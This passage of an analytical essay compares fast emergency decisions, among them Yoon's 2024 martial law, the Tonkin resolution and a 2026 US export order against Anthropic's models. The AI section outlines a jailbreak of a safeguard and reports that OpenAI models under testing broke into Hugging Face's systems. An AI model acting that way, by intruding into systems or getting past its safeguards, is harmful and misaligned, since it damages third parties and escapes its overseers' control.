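The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution let Congress end it at any time by a vote of both houses, which the president could not veto. Congress took more than six years to repeal it, and did so through an ordinary law, which President Nixon signed in January 1971. Nixon said he did not need the resolution, because as commander-in-chief he could protect the troops already in Vietnam. American forces fought on for another two years.

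### Six hours of martial law in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, had faced a National Assembly controlled by the opposition Democratic Party since he took office in 2022. The party had moved to impeach one official after another and was cutting his budget. At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, Yoon declared martial law on television, saying it would protect the country from North Korean communist forces. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) notes that he accused the opposition of sympathising with the North but offered no direct evidence. About an hour later, the military announced a ban on political activity and controls on the media.

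A South Korean president can declare martial law on his own authority, but he must lift it if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so both sides tried to reach the Assembly chamber. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, asked citizens in a live broadcast from his car to come to the Assembly and help legislators get in. The leader of Yoon's own party, Han Dong-hoon, also called for the decree to end, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*.

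Police had closed the gates. One legislator, Hong Kee-won, told the BBC (*Fear, fury and triumph*) that officers kept him out even after he showed identification, and that protesters lifted him over the fence. Others in the crowd stood in front of military vehicles, and one woman lay down between the wheels. Special forces landed in the grounds by helicopter and broke windows to get into the main building. Staff inside piled tables and sofas against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

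The speaker, Woo Won-shik, opened the session at 12:35 a.m., according to Newsday. People shouted at him to hurry because the soldiers were coming, and he asked them to be patient, according to To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law*. At 1:02 a.m. the 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that 18 of them belonged to Yoon's party. The troops began to leave within minutes. Yoon waited more than three hours before announcing that he would comply, and the cabinet lifted the decree at about 4:30 a.m.

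### What the Constitutional Court found

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and on 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office by eight votes to none. The verdict, translated in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, addresses each of his reasons for declaring an emergency. He had complained of 22 impeachment motions, but only two of the resulting trials were in progress that night. The laws he objected to had not taken effect, because he had blocked them. The cuts to the 2025 budget had not passed, and the 2024 budget was still in force. The court held that his suspicions of election fraud did not amount to a crisis. He could have dealt with all these problems using ordinary powers such as his veto.

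Yoon told the court that he had meant the decree only as a warning to the public. The judges did not believe him, given his orders that night. They found that he had told a commander to break down the doors and drag people out before the Assembly reached a quorum, and had called the national police chief six times. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had sent officers to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and the party leaders. Soldiers had also entered the National Election Commission without a warrant and filmed its computer systems.

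The court also listed presidents who had abused emergency powers between 1952 and 1980. Korean courts had condemned such abuses before, but only after the country had become a democracy and the people responsible had lost power (Won 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*).

### The drones over Pyongyang

In October 2024, two months before martial law, North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop propaganda leaflets. Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun gave a vague denial, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the flights. Tension rose, but there was no fighting.

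Prosecutors later charged Yoon with ordering the drone flights to provoke a North Korean attack that he could use as a pretext for martial law. By their account, he risked anything from a border clash to a full war. Yoon's lawyers replied that the mission had nothing to do with martial law. ABC News' *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026) reports that they called the flights a legitimate response to the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons North Korea had sent across the border that year. Because the balloons were real, the flights alone prove little, and the case depended on what Yoon intended.

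Two courts have accepted the prosecution's account of his intentions. In June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun of abuse of power and benefiting the enemy, and sentenced each to 30 years in prison. On 4 December the Seoul High Court cut both sentences to 23 years. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), it read the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the lower court had, requiring actual damage to the country's military interests. The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case* (2026) gives a different reason, that the judges treated the two charges as a single offence. But the appeal judges agreed with the lower court that Yoon had approved the operation to create the conditions for martial law. His lawyers maintain that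 the case rests on speculation.

Few South Koreans could have worked out in October 2024 what the flights were for. The flights were a military secret, and the main public accuser was North Korea, which most South Koreans had good reason to distrust. It took 20 months, a change of government and a special prosecutor to establish the purpose publicly. If the North had fired back, South Koreans would have seen the shelling without knowing what Yoon had intended.

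### The other trials

The most serious charge against Yoon is leading an insurrection. In February 2026 a court found that he had sent soldiers and police to stop the Assembly from doing its work, and sentenced him to life in prison. Both sides appealed, with prosecutors seeking the death penalty. The High Court is due to rule in January 2027.

In his closing statement in November, Yoon denied ordering anyone to arrest legislators or drag them out. According to Choi (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, Yoon cited telephone records to argue that the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, told his men at 12:24 a.m. to remove the legislators, before Yoon called him at 12:31. Yoon said the order had come from the defence minister and did not concern legislators. He also said he had expected the Assembly to overturn the decree, and that both sides had simply used their constitutional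 powers. That is hard to reconcile with the police at the gates, though Yoon says the troops were there to keep order.

One of Yoon's convictions became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for, among other things, shutting cabinet members out of the decision to declare martial law and later falsifying the official proclamation to hide this. The law requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that Yoon called 11 members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and that several of them testified that he told them of the decision without asking for their views. He told nine others too late or not at all. Yoon won one case, on a perjury charge over this meeting. The appeal judges thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum formal requirements.

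In September 2026 a court also gave prison terms of nine to 18 years to five former commanders who had carried out his orders, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kwak received the shortest term.

### Why Yoon failed where Hitler and Johnson succeeded

Hitler could point to a burning building and Johnson to urgent reports from two warships, but when Yoon declared martial law on 3 December, nothing had happened in South Korea that an ordinary person would call an emergency. His complaints were about impeachments and a budget, which the newspapers had covered for months. The people he accused of treason were the ones who would vote on his decree, and they knew without an investigation that he was wrong about them. If the drones had drawn a North Korean attack in October or November, members of his own party would have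 found it much harder to vote against him that night, and soldiers would perhaps have found it harder to hesitate.

The lack of a trigger is only part of the explanation, because a legislature also has to be able to act on its doubts. The German and South Korean constitutions had nearly the same safeguard, a majority vote that obliged the president to withdraw his emergency measures. In Germany, the president had dissolved the Reichstag four weeks before the fire, so it could not vote. South Korean presidents cannot dissolve the Assembly, so Yoon could stop the vote only by keeping its members out of the building.

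Yoon needed soldiers and police to obey him, and too few did. Göring had spent a month filling the Prussian police with men who wanted to arrest communists. Yoon had appointed loyal commanders, but their soldiers mostly declined to use force against a crowd that was filming them. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, also credits the opposition's speed and the votes from Yoon's own side. Opposition leaders had already said publicly in September that Yoon was preparing martial law, which his office called groundless.

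Johnson's success is the more troubling one for anyone who trusts legislatures. Congress was sitting, nobody threatened its members, and two days of questions about the cables might well have exposed Herrick's doubts. But most members trusted the president, did not want to look weak while American ships were apparently under fire, and believed him when he said he wanted no wider war. The Korean opposition, by contrast, already distrusted Yoon and had a great deal to lose if he succeeded, since its leaders were on the list of people to find.

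Luck also played a part. Enough legislators for a majority had reached the Assembly by around midnight, but many could not get into the chamber. They voted about an hour later, with soldiers already inside the building. If the troops had sealed the chamber first, the members could not have used their legal right to end martial law.

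## Two AI alarms in 2026: the order against Anthropic's models and the debate in Congress

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials had taken about a day to decide, and the company withdrew both models for everyone within hours. That September, staff at AI laboratories warned publicly that AI could kill humanity, and members of both parties in Congress called for new laws. None of the bills they promoted appears to have passed by early December.

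### The months before the order

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and gave it only to selected companies, because the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the government later approved a list of 111 more organisations. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China, and the security agencies trusted Anthropic somewhat less as a result. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

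Anthropic had also quarrelled with the Pentagon, which labelled it a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons.

Fable 5, which Anthropic released on Tuesday 9 June, belonged to the same class of models as Mythos but had safeguards against helping hackers. American and British officials had reviewed it beforehand. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited, but did not require, AI companies to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that on 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for more, including mandatory tests by outside experts and a government power to block dangerous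 models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. No such law existed on 12 June, when officials decided they wanted Fable 5 withdrawn.

### From a phone call to an order

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak" in Fable, a way around the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

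Accounts differ on how the subject came up. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised it during a call arranged for something else. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked the company for feedback.

The fullest account of the next day is Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), which relies mostly on anonymous officials and people close to the company. On Friday morning Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the cyber director Sean Cairncross and others discussed what to do. A White House official said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had proof. Officials asked for Amodei at about noon, according to a person close to Anthropic, and he was on the phone 75 minutes later. Over three calls he argued that the bypass was specific and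 far less dangerous than one that would defeat the safeguards altogether. He asked for more time and information, and did not promise to withdraw the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

The two sides disagree about whether he had a real choice. A senior White House official said they had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. The person close to Anthropic said nobody had begged or asked, and that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. About four hours passed between the first call and the order, which was enough time for a long argument followed by a 90-minute ultimatum.

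The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. The company could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had blocked access for everyone. If Jassy's conversation with Bessent was the trigger, the decision took little more than a day.

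### The "is informed" letter

Export control law gave Lutnick a standing power that he could use without declaring an emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, and the department does not have to publish a draft rule for comment. It has often used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* points out that the Anthropic letter was far broader, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

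Few people had to agree to the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to sign off on these letters.

Lawyers disputed whether the law allowed such a broad order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but he restricted access for all foreigners and named no military use.

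The order also depended on treating the use of a model as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable's users send questions and receive answers without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them. According to the Harvard essay, this would probably not be enough. The rules on releases inside the country already exempt software in the form that computers run, even though a determined expert can sometimes work back from it to the original code.

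In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written three days after the order, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible, unlike that of the Pentagon's designation. He also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which it would have had little reason to do if existing law clearly covered them.

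### The disagreement about the danger

Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard but disagreed about what an attacker would gain by doing the same. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who publicly defended the order, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. By its account, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic said no tester had found a method that defeated the safeguards in general. It suspected that no company could prevent every jailbreak, in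 which case the government's standard would stop all new model releases.

Nearly 80 security executives and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They wrote that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the models away from the people who defend computer systems. The first claim carries some weight because outsiders could test other models themselves, whereas the government had not published its evidence.

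Still, Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the flaw minor, and it later described the flaw as a little more serious. By the end of June, the company acknowledged that Amazon's method could find software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Testing the competing claims publicly would have required Amazon's full findings and the NSA's opinion of them, and would surely have taken longer than an afternoon.

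Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to cut ties with the company, while Sacks said the two matters were separate. The public record does not establish why officials made the decision. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, so the government's concern extended beyond Anthropic.

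### Eighteen days to a reversal

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Allied governments had also lost access to a model that some of their institutions were already using. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a system that British hospitals were piloting. On 18 June members of the House sent the department a letter questioning the order, which they said appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

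Lutnick eased the order on Friday 26 June. In his second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), he wrote that there were now adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos. The exemption covered named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. On Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable became available to the public again the next day, while Anthropic restored Mythos only to American organisations that the government had approved.

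In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick justified the limited return of Mythos by citing Anthropic's "significant progress" and its promise to work with the government on standards and releases, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The final terms included a commitment to look for security risks and deal with them, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. Officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. If those reports are right, the officials settled for less. The anger of allies, the lawsuit and the experts' letter may all have helped, and Rozenshtein thought the government also feared that a long ban would shake confidence in American AI, but no published document shows how much any of these mattered.

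No court appears to have ruled on the order before it ended, and Congress examined it only afterwards. At the July hearing Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's reported role. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, and said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told another member that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order, so a company that receives a request under that process now has to consider what happened to Fable.

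### The Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The June order had concerned what hackers might do with a model, but this time the models carried out the intrusion themselves, which made it harder for politicians to treat loss of control as science fiction. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, later wrote to congressional leaders that recent incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public systems had removed any lingering doubt about the danger.

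Politicians became much more vocal after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked there for four months, and he accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The head of Anthropic's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, replied that AI could indeed kill humanity. He put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10 percent, and stayed in his job. Coxon's warning drew 142 million views on the social network X, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, although Amodei and others had been saying similar things for years. Axios attributed the greater attention to tone and timing, and noted that the Hugging Face incident had already rattled Washington.

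By the following afternoon, senators from both parties had voiced alarm. Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said AI companies were in a blind race to build "a death machine". Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the need to beat China in AI, called the risks frightening and said the industry needed guardrails.

Nobody could verify the warning in time, as with the forecast of financial collapse in 2008. But the 2008 forecast came from senior officials, while this warning came from employees of the companies concerned, and the president denied it.

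### The bills

Legislators had no shortage of proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several of the main ones.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Position in mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), House | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Sponsors promoting it |
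| Hawley and Blumenthal, Senate | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors asking leaders for a vote |
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), House | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Sponsors seeking support |
| John Kennedy (Republican), Senate | Require a kill switch that companies, not the government, control | Blocked on 16 September |
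| John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), Senate | Text not yet public | Under negotiation |
| Bernie Sanders (independent), Senate, and Greg Casar (Democrat), House | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people | In the Senate Commerce Committee |

Some of these proposals were older than the alarm. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that Obernolte and Trahan had a draft by early June, before the order against Anthropic. Kingdon's theory suggests that a window would favour a finished proposal like theirs, but several groups had proposals, and they wanted different things. The Lieu–Moran bill would have given one department an explicit power to do roughly what Lutnick did with an export rule. Kennedy wanted the government to have no such power.

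The override of state laws was the most divisive part of the Obernolte–Trahan bill. Some safety campaigners and Democrats disliked it because they feared trading state protections for a weak federal standard. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted strong standards and independent testing. Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected the president's claim that the danger was a hoax, still thought the industry should first work out how to regulate itself.

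### Why nothing passed before the recess

Trump wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would give China the lead. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Johnson had already signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before it left for a six-week recess ending after the November election. The Speaker's party controls which bills reach the House floor, so his position was nearly enough to stop AI legislation there.

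The Senate's leaders were less hostile, but they had no bill that could win 60 votes. Thune, the majority leader, was unsure whether his own bill with Klobuchar would advance. John Barrasso, his deputy, saw nothing ready for a vote and cited the crowded calendar. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its policy lunch on 15 September, one week after Coxon's resignation.

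Kennedy tried to pass his kill switch bill by unanimous consent, the Senate's fastest procedure. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, report that he chose this route because he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election, and probably in the short session after it. He made the request on 16 September, and a single objection, from his fellow Republican Rand Paul, blocked it (Touchberry (2026), *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*).

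The approaching election made delay easier but cannot fully explain it, because Congress passed the bank rescue a month before the 2008 election. The president and the leaders of both parties wanted that law, and members could see from falling share prices what harm waiting might do. In September 2026, members who went home without voting could see no immediate damage.

### After the election

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate, "in my view AI is a national emergency". The statement had no legal force, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed, and his bill had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September. He plans to bring it back in the new Congress, which the Democrats will control from January 2027 after winning both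 houses in November.

Sanders spoke of lost jobs and human extinction, and Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reports that he also pointed to the election as evidence of public discontent with AI. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, and that in a Politico poll about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll supports him better than the ballot measures do, because people can oppose a data centre over its electricity use without having any view on superintelligence.

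Under the new majority, Johnson will no longer control the House floor, which was one of the obstacles in September. Democrats will also choose which bills get hearings, and before the election Lieu was proposing a joint bipartisan committee on AI. But most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, adds that they will have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto would take many Republican votes.

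### One signature or sixty votes

In June, Jassy's concern reached a cabinet secretary in a single conversation, and a handful of officials settled the matter the next day, needing only Lutnick's signature. In September, supporters of a law had to persuade the Speaker, 60 senators and a president who had called the danger a hoax, and failing with any of the three could stop them. Trump's remark about existing regulatory power was accurate in that his administration, which saw no need for new legislation, had already withdrawn by letter a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

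Officials who rely on a standing power can use only what the law already offers. In June they wanted Anthropic to fix a flaw or withdraw the model, but the power they had was to restrict foreigners' access. The restriction cut off American customers too, only because the company could not tell them from foreign ones. A statute written for the purpose could have included a test for dangerous models, a deadline for repairs and a right of appeal. But Lutnick could withdraw his letter after 18 days, whereas Congress might have taken years to undo a bad law passed in the week after Coxon's resignation.

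The difference in speed is partly due to what each measure was meant to do. The June order dealt with a particular flaw in one company's products, while the September bills would have regulated an entire industry, in some cases because of a forecast that many legislators did not believe. That would have been harder for any legislature, even one that needed only a simple majority and had no election approaching.

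## What made decisions fast and what decided their content

Most of the emergency decisions described so far were signed less than three weeks after the event that triggered them. Times in the table run from the first alarming event, except in the pandemic rows, where they run from the WHO's announcement of 11 March 2020 because the pandemic has no single starting day.

| Decision | Trigger | Days | Legal route | Text ready beforehand | Request cut |
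|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstag fire decree, 1933 | Fire in the parliament | 1 | Standing power | Only earlier decrees to copy | No |
| Tonkin resolution, 1964 | Reported naval attack | 3 to the last vote, 6 to signature | Statute | Yes, a draft from May | No |
| AUMF, 2001 | 11 September attacks | 3 to the last vote, 7 to signature | Statute | No | Yes |
| PATRIOT Act, 2001 | 11 September attacks | 45 | Statute | In part, from old requests | Yes |
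| Federal Reserve loan to AIG, 2008 | Lehman's failure | 1 | Standing power | No | No |
| Bank rescue law, 2008 | Lehman's failure | 18 | Statute | A memo, not a bill | Checks added, but buying power widened |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Pandemic | 14 | Statute | Yes, an influenza bill | Slightly, by adding regular votes |
| English lockdown rules, 2020 | Pandemic | 15 | Standing power | None known | No |
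| CARES Act, 2020 | Pandemic | 16 | Statute | No | Conditions added to the corporate fund |
| Hungary's Act XII, 2020 | Pandemic | 19 | Statute | None known | No |
| Martial law in Seoul, 2024 | None | No date to count from | Standing power | Yes, in secret | No, but overturned within hours |
| Order against Anthropic's models, 2026 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | 1 | Standing power | No | No |
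| AI bills, September 2026 | A public warning from a departing employee | Nothing passed | Statute | Several rival bills | Not applicable |

### Speed, drafts and votes

All three one-day decisions relied on standing emergency powers. Statutes usually took longer, even when hardly anyone opposed them, but Britain's 2025 steel law passed in a day. Governments with standing powers did not always use them quickly. English ministers had been able to order a lockdown since 2008, but they took so long to decide whether to close the country that their order took effect a day after the much longer Coronavirus Act.

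Earlier drafts affected the content of decisions more than their speed. The PATRIOT Act drew heavily on old material and took the longest, while the AUMF had no earlier draft and took six weeks less. The AUMF was also far shorter, which left less to argue about. Drafts shaped content because officials who had to produce a bill in a week used the material they already had.

Whether a decision was fast or slow, the executive generally gave ground when it needed votes from people who objected. Congress narrowed both of those laws, the quick one and the slow one. Hungary's government already had the votes, and in 1964 the senators who had doubts did not press them. Decisions made under standing powers were not narrowed beforehand, because nobody outside the executive or the central bank had to agree to them.

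These patterns come from a small and uneven set of cases, and some of the numbers depend on the starting date. Counting the bank rescue from the collapse of Bear Stearns in March 2008 would give about 200 days instead of 18.

### Why legislators delegate

Posner and Vermeule offer a general explanation for the American cases, which is that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis. They take this claim from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the Weimar years who later joined the Nazi Party, but drop most of his philosophy.

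Legislators have little reason to prepare for a crisis. Rules written in advance might well be fairer, since nobody yet knows whom they will help or hurt, but for the same reason no group pushes hard for them. So when a crisis comes, the executive relies on old statutes. In 1933 President Roosevelt regulated the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. After the attacks of 2001, the Bush administration targeted al-Qaeda's money partly under a 1977 law that Congress had passed to restrict the president's power to seize property.

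The executive then asks for new powers. By this point a visible event has shown ordinary people that the danger is real, but it is much less clear how large the danger is or what would reduce it. The experts disagree, some of what they know is secret, and they struggle to explain the rest even to politicians. Legislators know how little they understand. In ordinary times they could do nothing, which is easy in Congress, but now the public demands action.

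Once legislators have to act, the executive's proposal has a large advantage because it already exists, while they have either no alternative or too many to choose from in time. The few leaders who negotiate are highly visible, and they fear that voters will blame them for the next attack or failed bank. Other members fear this less because they share the blame with hundreds of colleagues. Paul Ryan, a Republican who voted for the bank rescue, said his colleagues' first choice was for the bill to pass while they voted against it. On 29 September 2008 too many of them acted on that preference, and the bill failed. The defeat added a second fear, that Congress could not agree on any economic policy, which put more pressure on members to give in.

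According to Posner and Vermeule, Congress usually grants the executive most, but not all, of the power it asks for. A calm and sensible legislator in the same position might delegate just as much, so their argument does not depend on panic. It also allows for bargaining, in which the side more desperate for a deal concedes more. That side is often the executive, as it was over the PATRIOT Act's sunset clause.

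### The Madisonian reply

Posner and Vermeule argue against a view they name after James Madison, a main drafter of the US Constitution. On the Madisonian view, the executive may act only after public debate and with clear authority from Congress. If it cannot wait, it may act until Congress can meet, and must then ask for approval. The House responds quickly to the public mood, the Senate slows hasty bills, and the courts review what the executive does.

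Posner and Vermeule think this Madisonian view is hopelessly optimistic in a crisis. In 2008 the Senate sped up the bailout bill by voting before the House's second attempt, to put pressure on the House, and by adding tax breaks to win votes. A Madisonian could answer that Congress changed all three of the American laws they discuss, and that some of the changes, such as the narrowing of the AUMF, mattered. The disagreement is partly about how much a change must achieve to count as deliberation.

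They say they would have been proved wrong if Congress had rejected the bank rescue altogether, handled the mortgage purchases through its own committees (as it handled many detailed spending decisions in the nineteenth century), or responded to the attacks of 2001 with a law restricting the president in future security emergencies.

The CARES Act comes closest to the second of these. Mitch McConnell, not the Treasury, introduced the first bill, and Congress decided how to divide most of the $2.2 trillion. The corporate fund, which gave officials the most discretion, made up less than a quarter of the total. Congress also cut back the Justice Department's request for a power to pause court proceedings, which suggests that legislators in a hurry could still tell what they needed to pass from what an official had merely asked for.

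The Tonkin resolution fits Posner and Vermeule's theory well, since members of Congress knew very little and delegated almost everything. But some of the ignorance that the theory treats as unavoidable was chosen, because members could have found out more by asking for the ships' logs, as Wayne Morse urged.

Hungary's parliament delegated more power than Congress did in 2008 or 2020, probably because Viktor Orbán's allies held two-thirds of the seats and would have followed him whether or not they were uncertain about the virus. In Seoul, almost none of the theory's conditions held, because there was no visible event and the legislators were certain of the facts.

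The argument also assumes that the executive wants more power. Without that, the pressure to delegate is much weaker, as the AI alarm of September 2026 shows. There was plenty of uncertainty and considerable public concern, but the president opposed new legislation, so Congress had several competing bills and no executive request to unite behind.

### Why Bush was bolder in 2001 than in 2008

Posner and Vermeule also ask how far an executive will go within these limits. After September 2001, the Bush administration defied laws on surveillance and torture and claimed a constitutional right to do so. In 2008, it stretched some statutes, made no constitutional argument, and asked Congress for the money.

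They doubt that the law explains the difference, because the administration stretched statutes in both crises and asked Congress for a war authorization without ever conceding that it needed one. They also doubt that the threat was plainly worse in 2001, because the worst possible outcomes in both crises were catastrophes whose probability nobody could estimate. They think fear explains little, because frightened people may want either a stronger president or protection from one.

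They give most weight to trust. Bush's approval rating rose above 80 percent after the attacks but was in the 30s just before the financial crisis. The share of Americans who thought him honest and trustworthy fell from more than 60 percent in July 2001 to 40 percent in January 2007. He had also been president for less than a year when the planes struck, but for almost eight when the banks failed, so it was easier to blame him for the second crisis.

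The burdens also fell on different people. Most of the people the government detained or attacked after 2001 were foreigners. The bank rescue took money from American taxpayers and appeared to give it to American financiers, and voters wanted their representatives to have a say. Posner and Vermeule admit that this contrast is imperfect, since Muslim Americans bore burdens from the response to the attacks that other Americans did not.

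The later cases support the point about trust, but trust explains what leaders succeed in doing better than it explains what they attempt. President Yoon declared martial law despite being deeply unpopular, and his unpopularity helps to explain why he failed. The Biden administration tried to cancel about $430 billion of student debt without a new law, although that plan divided Americans into winners and losers much as the bank rescue had.

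By the same reasoning, the order against Anthropic should have been easier to impose because it formally restricted only foreigners, but export law gave officials no choice about that limit.

### Romano's "Iron Law"

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, agrees that legislators in a crisis know too little, but she worries more about the laws they then write. Her *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* sets out a pattern in American financial law:

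- A crisis drives Congress to act while it has little information about what went wrong.
- Congress adopts solutions off the rack that often fit the problem badly.
- The law has flaws that are inevitable because financial markets keep changing.
- The many veto points in American government make the law hard to revise or repeal.

In *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano tests part of this by comparing major financial laws that followed crises with those that did not. The House often took up the crisis laws under restrictive rules, which let the majority's leaders block amendments that might have passed. It typically took up the others under open rules or by unanimous agreement. Congress also often passed the crisis laws without a hearing on the bill itself, where witnesses can point out drafting mistakes. Although the crisis laws received less scrutiny,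 they led to much larger increases in regulation than the others did.

The evidence on floor rules is more convincing than the evidence on missing hearings, because congressional committees now hold fewer hearings on bills than they did in the 1980s, even outside crises. Neither is direct evidence that a law is bad. Romano reasonably infers that a bill with less scrutiny is likely to be less well made. The CARES Act's ban on requiring tax transcripts for one of its loan programmes is the kind of mistake that a hearing might have caught.

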